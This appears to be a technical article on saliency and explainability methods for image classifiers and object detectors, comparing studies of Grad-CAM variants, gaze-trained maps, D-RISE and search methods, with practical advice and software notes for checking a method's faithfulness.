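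Reliability depends partly on the method. Grad-CAM, which cannot separate objects of the same class, had the lowest insertion score on COCO for every detector in the main comparisons by Yamauchi and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues. The detector can also make a method better or worse. For example, Guided Backpropagation becomes a plain gradient on EfficientDet and produces a checkerboard on Faster R-CNN. Among the better methods, which one scores highest often depends on the test. A reliability result therefore applies to one method on one detector under one test, and an engineer who changes any of the three needs to check reliability again.

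## Does a method that works on classifiers also work on detectors?

Software that produces saliency maps for both classifiers and detectors may be reliable on only one of them. The few studies that tested the same method, or close versions of it, on both tasks suggest that a gain on classifiers tends to shrink on detectors, and one found opposite results on the two tasks. All of these studies changed more than the task, so other differences could also explain the results.

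### Human gaze as a saliency map

The most detailed of these studies is *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023). The team scored maps of where people looked in a photo as if these were saliency maps, and compared them with maps from Grad-CAM and related methods.

| | Classifiers | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ResNet-50, Xception | YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN |
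| Photos | 144 from ImageNet, in 18 classes | Two sets of 160 driving scenes |
| What people did | Named the object, or explained its label | Searched for every car, truck and bus |
| What the map explains | One class score | All detections together |
| Largest area edited in the tests | The whole photo | The total area of the detected boxes |

The gaze data for classifiers came from an earlier experiment. For the driving scenes, the team tracked the eyes of 49 people viewing the first set and 27 viewing the second.

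Liu and colleagues' deletion score measures how far the model's confidence falls, so higher scores are better for both deletion and insertion. On classifiers, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps scored higher than gaze maps. On detectors, gaze maps mostly scored higher than the gradient maps, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors use similar information and that current methods fail to capture it.

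### FullGrad-CAM

The gradient maps for detectors included two new methods. FullGrad-CAM multiplies gradient and activation position by position, which avoids the averaging that makes Grad-CAM merge objects. If $g^{k,m}$ is the gradient of detection $m$'s class score with respect to channel $k$, the map is

$$M = \sum_m \mu\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g^{k,m} \odot A^k\Big)\Big)$$

where $\mu$ rescales each detection's map to run from 0 to 1. FullGrad-CAM++ also sets negative gradients to zero. The formula resembles ODAM without the blur, except that it adds up the maps of all detections.

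Adding up the maps hides the main advantage of the new methods. Suppose the grid for the street photo has three cells, one each for the left-hand person, the right-hand person and the road. FullGrad-CAM's maps for the two people are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which add up to (1, 1, 0). Grad-CAM gives (1, 1, 0) for each person, or (2, 2, 0) in total. Both totals rank the cells in the same order, so they get the same deletion and insertion scores.

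The new maps matched human gaze better than Grad-CAM's on both detectors. But when Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 COCO photos, plain Grad-CAM scored better on faithfulness. The last column of the table is for HAG-XAI, which the team trained on gaze data.

| Objects explained | Score (higher is better) | FullGrad-CAM | Grad-CAM | HAG-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detections | Deletion | 0.521 | 0.741 | 0.756 |
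| | Insertion | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.133 |
| One random object per photo | Deletion | 0.407 | 0.647 | 0.679 |
| | Insertion | 0.005 | 0.129 | 0.160 |

The last two rows are surprising, because the method that separates objects should do better when the map is of a single object. Grad-CAM also did poorly against D-RISE and ODAM in other studies. The missing blur is one likely cause. The gradient is concentrated in a small area of the layer that the team used for YOLOv5s, so FullGrad-CAM may give a high rank to too little of the object for the detector to recognise it.

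### Training a method on gaze data

HAG-XAI starts from the same product of gradient and activation but has eight adjustable parameters. Four of them set how much positive and negative values count, through a function applied separately to the gradients and the activations:

$$\varphi(z) = a^{+}\max(z, 0) + a^{-}\min(z, 0)$$

With $a^{+} = 1$, this is a ReLU if $a^{-} = 0$ and the absolute value if $a^{-} = -1$. The other four parameters set the width and strength of two blurs, one for the gradient and one for the finished map. For detectors, HAG-XAI also gives every object's map the same total so that small objects stay visible. Training adjusts the parameters until the maps match the gaze maps as closely as possible.

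After training on human gaze, the classifiers' saliency maps matched human gaze better but were slightly less faithful in most cases. The detectors' maps improved in both respects, except on the deletion metric for Faster R-CNN. In the 2024 journal version, users also trusted the gaze-trained maps more on both tasks, even though the classifiers' maps had usually become less faithful.

The team also tested the parts of HAG-XAI separately on the detectors, and the results suggest that most of the gain came from the blurs.

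| Version (higher is better) | YOLOv5s deletion | YOLOv5s insertion | Faster R-CNN deletion | Faster R-CNN insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three parts | 0.448 | 0.010 | 0.776 | 0.056 |
| Blurs only | 0.561 | 0.081 | 0.669 | 0.132 |
| Blurs, $\varphi$ and equal totals | 0.566 | 0.084 | 0.670 | 0.129 |

On YOLOv5s, the blurs alone account for about 95% of the improvement in both scores. The gaze data still determined the blurs' width, but an ordinary blur of similar width might work as well. Grad-CAM maps for classifiers are already smooth because software enlarges them from a coarse grid, which may be why gaze training did not make them more faithful.

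The trained function $\varphi$ also turned negative gradients into positive values. This made the maps more like human gaze, but a bright area can mark evidence either for or against the class.

### Do people and detectors use the same information?

The gaze results don't establish this. People who search a street for vehicles look at the vehicles, and the detector tests edit only as much area as the detected boxes cover. With a gaze map, most of the edited area therefore falls on the right objects, whichever parts of them the detector uses. In the classifier experiment, people only had to name or explain one object. A useful control would be a map that fills the detected boxes and blurs their edges. If it scored as well as the gaze map, the gaze map's score would show only that people had found the vehicles.

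On Faster R-CNN, the deletion result is also reversed, with both FullGrad-CAM methods scoring above human gaze. Liu and colleagues discount this because the maps contain a grid pattern, which they trace to the step that pools each region into 7 by 7 cells. Deleting pixels in a grid pattern leaves scattered holes, which may disrupt a photo more than a solid patch of the same area. The table supports this explanation, since blurring the maps lowered the deletion score and more than doubled the insertion score. But without the deletion score, insertion is the only evidence that gaze maps are more faithful for this detector.

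If human-like maps were generally more faithful, the two properties should rise and fall together from image to image. They barely do:

| Correlation with similarity to human gaze | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion score | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Deletion score | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Even for the largest of these correlations, similarity to gaze accounts for about 3% of the variation in the insertion score. The correlations also combine maps from FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++, so each photo seems to count twice, which would overstate their statistical significance.

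### Weighted Integrated Gradients

Tran and colleagues changed less between the two tasks. Their method weights the baselines of Integrated Gradients, giving more weight to those for which hiding fewer top-ranked pixels halves the model's score. If that takes 1,000 pixels with a black baseline and 4,000 with a white one, the black baseline gets four times the weight. For detectors, they kept the baselines and weighting rule and changed only the score being explained, which became the raw class score of the most confident detection.

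They compared the method with Expected Gradients. A lower deletion score is better. The overlap score measures how well the top-ranked pixels match the object's labelled outline, and higher is better. Each cell gives the Expected Gradients score, the weighted version's score and the relative improvement, in that order.

| Model | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
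| Seven classifiers | Improved by 19.4% to 36.0% | Improved by 5.7% to 18.6% |
| RetinaNet | 0.0941 to 0.0782 (16.9%) | 0.389 to 0.398 (2.4%) |
| RT-DETR | 0.0142 to 0.0127 (10.5%) | 0.366 to 0.425 (16.1%) |

The method improved every score on both detectors, one of which is a transformer. Both deletion gains were smaller than the smallest gain on any classifier, although Tran and colleagues describe the detector gains as "squarely within the classification range". The detector test used only 80 COCO photos and, unlike the classifier test, included no significance tests, so the absolute gain of 0.0015 on RT-DETR could easily be due to chance.

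The deletion test favours the method, so the overlap score is the more independent check, although it measures plausibility. RetinaNet's overlap score hardly improved.

Anyone who applies the method to a detector should also choose the target output slot once, on the original photo, and keep it throughout the calculation. As written, the published formula picks the slot with the highest class score for each image the detector receives, so hiding the left-hand person in the street photo could switch the target to the right-hand person partway through. Users should consider the extra computation too, since on classifiers the weighted version took 3.45 seconds per image and Expected Gradients took 0.60.

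### Masking and search on both tasks

In the 2026 PhaseWin study, Gu and colleagues applied four kinds of masking and search to three ImageNet classifiers and two text-prompted detectors. The table gives insertion scores for correct predictions, with the detectors tested on COCO. The search scores for the classifiers and Grounding DINO come from photos divided into 50 segments.

| Method (higher is better) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 | Grounding DINO | Florence-2 |
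|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.653 | 0.793 | 0.520 | 0.768 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.598 | 0.767 | 0.479 | 0.762 |
| Random masks (RISE or D-RISE) | 0.636 | 0.463 | 0.608 | 0.441 | 0.748 |
| HSIC or D-HSIC | 0.676 | 0.441 | 0.613 | 0.378 | 0.535 |

Greedy search ranks first on every model, as expected, since it optimises nearly the same score used to rank the methods. But its lead over random masks is smaller on the detectors: 18% on Grounding DINO and 3% on Florence-2, compared with 29% to 41% on the classifiers.

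The lead may shrink more because of the output being explained than because of the detector. On Florence-2, the search uses only the position of the box. When the test on Grounding DINO tracked only the box's IoU, the lead almost disappeared there too, at 0.848 to 0.840. When it tracked only the class score, greedy search led 0.594 to 0.508. Classifiers don't output boxes, so a classifier study cannot show how methods compare at explaining a box's position.

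HSIC, a dependence measure, transfers less consistently from classifiers to detectors. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that HSIC was as faithful as the best earlier masking methods on ImageNet and up to eight times faster, and that it could also explain YOLOv4's detections. In the 2026 tests, HSIC matched or beat random masks on two of the three classifiers with 1,536 runs instead of 5,000. On Florence-2 it did much worse than random masks, with a deletion score of 0.273 against 0.097, where lower is better. The smaller number of runs may be part of the reason. HSIC may also do worse because it measures how strongly a region affects the output but not in which direction, so it can give a high rank to a region that interferes with the detection.

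On the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14, PhaseWin needed half as many runs as greedy search and kept 97% of the insertion score. On the detector Grounding DINO, it reduced the number of runs further but lost more of the score.

These results give little evidence about how well gradient methods carry over from classifiers to detectors, because Gu and colleagues tested different ones on each. The classifier tests included plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, while the detector tests included Grad-CAM and ODAM.

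### Which properties carry over?

Properties that follow directly from a method's formula hold for any suitable target. The contributions in a weighted Integrated Gradients map add up to the photo's score minus the weighted average score of the baselines, whether the score comes from a classifier or from one fixed slot of a detector. Masking methods need only the model's output for both. Weaknesses that come from the formula also remain, and some, such as Grad-CAM's averaging, matter more on detectors.

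Users have to measure a method's faithfulness again when they move it from a classifier to a detector. They also have to determine its settings again, because these can differ even between two detectors. For example, HAG-XAI learned to blur the gradient for YOLOv5s but the finished saliency map for Faster R-CNN, because the team took the gradients from different parts of the two networks.

### A controlled comparison

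A researcher could isolate the effect of the task by training one backbone, freezing it, and attaching both a classifier and a detector to it. Both models would then use the same image features. The first test photos should each contain a single labelled object, so that both class scores refer to that object. The saliency method, layer, fill and edited area should also be the same for both models.

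The researcher could then compare the gap between two methods across the tasks. Suppose method A's insertion score is 0.60 on the classifier and 0.35 on the detector, and method B's is 0.50 and 0.40. Both methods score lower on the detector, which may only mean that the detector loses objects more easily in edited photos. A scores 0.10 higher than B on the classifier but 0.05 lower on the detector, so the choice of method depends on the task. Repeating the calculation on random samples of the photos would show whether this reversal could be due to chance.

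The researcher would next test photos with several objects, and then maps of the box edges. Each step changes one thing, so the researcher could see whether a method fails because of the detector's architecture, the neighbouring objects or the box. A study of human gaze would also need to use the same people, instructions and photos for both models.

Freezing the backbone may make the detector less accurate, because detectors usually adjust the backbone during training. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with a detector whose backbone was also trained, to check that the result holds for the kind of model people use.

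## How should a practitioner choose a method and check it?

No saliency method does best on every model and every test, so a practitioner has to choose one for their question and then check it on their own model. The quickest way to choose is to rule methods out first by question, then by access to the model, type of model and time, in that order.

### Choosing two methods

The question has to be about a specific number that the model computes. "Why is this car's box wrong?" is too vague, because the class or any of the four edges could be wrong. For "Why is the right edge at 640 and not at 600?", the target score is the position of one edge. D-RISE, EIVE and the search methods can't answer this second question in their published forms, because they make one map for the whole detection.

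Next, the practitioner should consider their access to the model. Someone who can compute gradients through it can use almost any method, but someone who can only send photos to an online service and get boxes back is limited to masking and search. They should also check what the service omits, such as detections below a confidence cut-off or all but the top class of each box.

The type of model matters most for methods that use its internal signals. G-CAME doesn't suit DETR-type detectors, while EIVE works only on them. On a transformer detector, ODAM can use either backbone or encoder features, and the user should try both.

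Time often decides the rest. Nguyen and colleagues timed three methods on a Tesla T4, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2018.

| Method | Seconds per image | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-CAME | About 0.5 | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |
| D-CLOSE | About 70 | 1.9 hours | 19 hours |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | About 99 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

A newer graphics card will probably be faster, so the user should first time ten images on their own machine. Checks add to that time, and a randomisation test, for example, at least doubles it because it needs at least one more map per detection.

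The user can then shortlist two methods that work differently, so that they are less likely to fail in the same way.

| Target score | With gradients | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Class score of a classifier | Grad-CAM and occlusion | RISE and occlusion |
| Class score of one detection | ODAM and D-RISE | D-RISE and Visual Precision Search |
| Position of one box edge | ODAM or a plain gradient, and covering regions by hand | Covering regions by hand |
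| Score of a missed object | Gradient of the nearest candidate box, and D-RISE | D-RISE and Visual Precision Search |

To cover regions by hand, a practitioner hides one suspected region at a time, tries several fills, and records the target score for each. Both methods in each pair of output-only methods hide parts of the photo, so they should at least use different fills from each other.

A saliency method's results on another version of the same detector are a poor substitute for a test on the model in use. Andres and colleagues ran D-RISE on four sizes of YOLOv8 trained for the same robot workspace. The D-Deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.04 for the medium model, 0.09 for nano, 0.16 for large and 0.23 for small. The test used only 18 photos, so chance probably explains part of the spread.

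### The minimum check

A reasonable minimum is four tests on about 100 outputs, including some errors. With 100 outputs, a hit rate near 50% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

A practitioner should start with the randomisation test, because a method that fails it needs no further testing. The test involves randomising a copy of the model layer by layer from the output end and making the maps again. With a detector, the new maps should explain the same output slot as the originals. The practitioner should then compare the original and new maps by their pixel rankings and by their raw values, taken before the software rescales them.

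The tester should next run insertion and deletion tests and state what counts as a match, because this rule can change the score. In the battery photos that Andres and colleagues used, D-RISE maps for single batteries had a deletion score of 0.62 when any remaining battery counted as a match, and 0.03 when the match also had to overlap the original box. The tester should record the required class and IoU, the confidence cut-off, the fill used for removed pixels and the value given to a missing detection.

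To test a saliency map for one edge of a bounding box, the tester should track the position of that edge. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that maps for the four edges got similar scores when the test tracked the box's IoU or its overall movement, so those scores can't confirm that a map for the left edge explains the left edge rather than another one.

The planted-cue test takes the most work. The tester adds a small coloured square to the training photos of one class and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. The correct location is known only for test photos in which the square changes the copy's output, so the tester keeps those and counts how often the map's highest point falls on the square. If the square covers 1% of the photo, a random point would hit it about 1% of the time. The planted cue should resemble the suspected one, because a method that finds a square may still miss a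 blurred background.

The last test compares the map with trivial ones: a random ranking, an edge filter and, for a detector, the filled box. All pixels in a filled box tie, so the tester has to rank them at random or from the centre outwards. Suppose the deletion scores are 0.40 for the random ranking, 0.15 for the filled box and 0.13 for the method. Then 0.25 of the method's 0.27 improvement over the random ranking comes from knowing where the object is, which the detector had already reported. The pointing game is unsuitable for this comparison because a filled box gets a perfect score whenever the box is right.

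Outsiders can't randomise or retrain a closed model, but they can compute a saliency map for an object that isn't in the image, such as a person on an empty stretch of road. If its raw values are as high as those in the map for an object that is present, the latter map may be noise. They can also run the planted-cue test on an open detector. A pass would show that the method can work, but it might still fail on the closed model.

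### When the two maps disagree

Two maps may disagree for trivial reasons, which the user should rule out first. They may explain different outputs, come from different layers or use different colour scales. D-RISE also uses random masks, so two runs may differ from each other as much as they differ from the ODAM map.

If the maps still disagree, both may be right, because a gradient shows the effect of small changes and masking shows the effect of hiding something. Suppose ODAM marks only the left-hand person in the street photo, while D-RISE also marks the bicycle. The user can cover the bicycle with grey, with a blur and with a patch of road:

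| Score of the left-hand person, originally 0.9 | What to conclude |
|---|---|
| About 0.6 with every fill | The detector uses the bicycle |
| 0.6 with grey, 0.9 with the others | The grey patch probably caused the fall |
| 0.9 with every fill | The detector doesn't need the bicycle while the rest is visible |

In the third case, the bicycle might still matter when something hides part of the person, so the user could cover both together. If no test like this gives a clear answer, the bicycle's role remains unknown, and averaging the maps or keeping the neater one would hide that uncertainty. Agreement between the maps wouldn't prove them right either, since both methods could be highlighting edges in the photo.

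### A medical classifier and a scanner mark

Suppose a hospital suspects that its classifier recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays partly by a letter that one scanner prints in the corner. Grad-CAM, applied to the "pneumonia" score, can show whether the corner seems to matter, but one cell of its coarse grid may contain part of a shoulder as well as the letter.

Occlusion suits the question better because the hospital already knows which region to test. For example, erasing the letter from pneumonia scans might lower the average score from 0.85 to 0.70, and pasting the letter onto healthy scans might raise the average from 0.10 to 0.30. If the same edits in the opposite corner barely change the scores, the classifier relies on the letter.

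Guided Backpropagation is unsuitable for this question because its maps barely depend on the classifier's last layer, and so is attention rollout, because it produces the same map for every class. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would miss a black letter. A comparison with radiologists' outlines would show only that the map lies outside the diseased area.

Even if the corner of the map is blank, the classifier could still be relying on differences between scanners, because scanners can also differ in contrast and noise across the whole image. A heatmap can't pinpoint a cue that is spread over the whole image. To check for one, the hospital could compare the classifier's scores between scanners for patients with the same diagnosis.

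### A driving detector with one bad edge

Suppose a detector finds a car but puts the right edge of its box at x = 640 when the car ends at x = 600. ODAM with the signs of its values kept, or a plain gradient, can help explain the position of that edge. Maps of the class score can't, and neither can D-RISE, EIVE or G-CAME.

In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, EfficientDet-D0 drew a box around a cat but left out its tail. The map for the bottom edge highlighted the end of the tail, and the team blamed the error on features of a nearby monitor. The map shows that the edge was sensitive to the tail, but it doesn't show that the monitor kept the edge from extending to include the tail, which the team could have tested by covering the monitor.

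For the car, the engineer could cover each region that might be causing the error, one at a time. If covering the car's shadow moves the edge from 640 to 605 and covering the lorry behind it moves the edge only to 638, the shadow accounts for most of the 40-pixel error. The engineer should follow the same candidate box throughout, because covering a region can make the detector select a different candidate, and that alone can make the edge jump.

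With a two-stage detector, the covering test deserves more weight than the map, because Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded from their deletion scores that the edge maps for Faster R-CNN were not faithful. Even a convincing result for one car wouldn't prove that shadows are a general problem. To show that, the engineer would need to test the detector on many photos of cars with and without shadows.

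### A closed detector that misses an object

If an online service fails to report a motorcycle and the user sees only the final detections, the user can't apply gradient, activation or attention methods, because these need access to the model's internals. The user can still use D-RISE or Visual Precision Search, with the motorcycle's true box and class as the target.

Both need the service to return something. In two of the examples from Padmanabhan and colleagues, EfficientDet-D0 gave the nearest box a score of 0.13 for a missed motorcycle and 0.31 for a couch with a cat on it. Both scores were below the 0.5 cut-off, so a closed service with that cut-off would have returned neither box. If the service also returns no similar box for any masked photo, every mask gets a weight of zero and D-RISE produces a blank map. The user should set the cut-off as low as the service allows.

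The cost is also easy to underestimate. D-RISE with 2,000 masks needs 2,000 model calls per photo, and a full search over 50 segments needs 2,550 calls per object. At a tenth of a cent per call, that is $2.00 per photo for D-RISE and $2.55 per object for the full search.

If the search finds a version of the photo in which the service reports the motorcycle, the user should go back to the original and cover only the suspected cause, such as the rider. Neither method can prove whether the detector never formed a usable candidate or formed one and later discarded it, because the user sees the same result in both cases.

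### Software

The simplest route to D-RISE in Python is Microsoft's *Vision Explanation Methods*, but its default settings are unsuitable for most detectors. It uses 25 masks on a 4 by 4 grid. Suppose the similarity score varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each pixel is visible in about 12 of the 25 masks, so its average has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{12.5}} \approx 0.11$$

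With 5,000 masks, the standard error is 0.008. One grid cell would also cover 250 by 150 pixels of the street photo, which is wider than the two people together.

A coarse grid isn't always harmful. In the robot workspace, Andres and colleagues got a D-Deletion score of 0.050 with a 4 by 4 grid and 0.044 with a 16 by 16 grid. But they used far more than 25 masks, and each photo held at most one person and one gripper, so no object had a neighbour of the same class. For a photo with several similar objects, a 16 by 16 grid and a few thousand masks are a safer start.

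The vision-explanation-methods documentation, *Generating Saliency Maps for Object Detection Models*, describes two more pitfalls. If the user forgets to supply a model, the main function loads a pretrained Faster R-CNN and explains that instead. If the detector finds nothing, the function stops with an error, so to explain a missed object the user has to call the lower-level function `DRISE_saliency`, which accepts a target box.

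The latest release of Microsoft's *vision-explanation-methods* package, 0.1.1, dates from September 2023, according to Safety CLI. DepScope gives the package 0 out of 25 for maintenance.

MATLAB has had a D-RISE function since version R2024a, according to MathWorks' *Explainability in Object Detection for MATLAB, TensorFlow, and PyTorch Models*. Andres and colleagues published their code for D-RISE and D-MFPP under a licence that adds terms for commercial use.

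For gradient methods on PyTorch models, Captum is the more current choice. Its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page lists version 0.9.0, which needs Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. Captum's developers retired its visual tool, Captum Insights, after version 0.8.0, so older tutorials that import it no longer work.

Captum explains one number per photo, so a detector needs a wrapper, a short piece of code that returns the chosen number. The wrapper should return the score from one fixed output slot. Captum's *FAQ* suggests summing several outputs where that makes sense, but summing all "person" scores would give one map for everyone in the photo. Using the highest "person" score is no safer, because it can switch from one person to another.

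Guided Backpropagation in Captum works properly only if the network defines its ReLUs as separate modules. When Captum hides part of an image, it fills the area with zero unless the user chooses another value, according to its *Feature Ablation* page. Zero is black for a detector that takes raw pixel values but the average colour for a classifier whose input has the average subtracted, so the same default can run a different test on each model.

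The grad-cam package lists classification, object detection and segmentation among its tasks, but that doesn't guarantee an instance-specific map. A quick check is to make maps for two neighbouring people. If the maps look the same, the method is not separating the two people.

DExT offers gradient maps for each edge of a bounding box, but its interactive version supports only EfficientDet, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN code comes from a 2017 project for Keras and TensorFlow, so it is more useful for repeating the published experiments than for explaining a new detector. Nguyen and colleagues released the code for ODExAI in 2025, and it is a starting point for comparing methods on YOLOX or Faster R-CNN.

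Some other toolkits support detectors directly. OpenVINO's explanation package includes masking and internal methods for classifiers and detectors, along with the pointing game, insertion and deletion metrics. In Xplique, the user specifies which box to explain, and PyTorch models need a wrapper (*Object detection* guide). RAITAP makes a separate map for each box, but its default cut-off of 0.5 (*Detection knobs* page) would remove weak detections, which are often the ones an engineer wants to understand.

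Quantus offers more than 35 scores for checking saliency methods on PyTorch and TensorFlow models, according to Ecosyste.ms. It includes both revised randomisation tests by Hedström and colleagues. Version 0.6.0, from about mid-2025, made several removal tests faster by processing images in batches (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of quantus*). The release notes don't mention detectors, so anyone testing one should expect to write the matching rule themselves.
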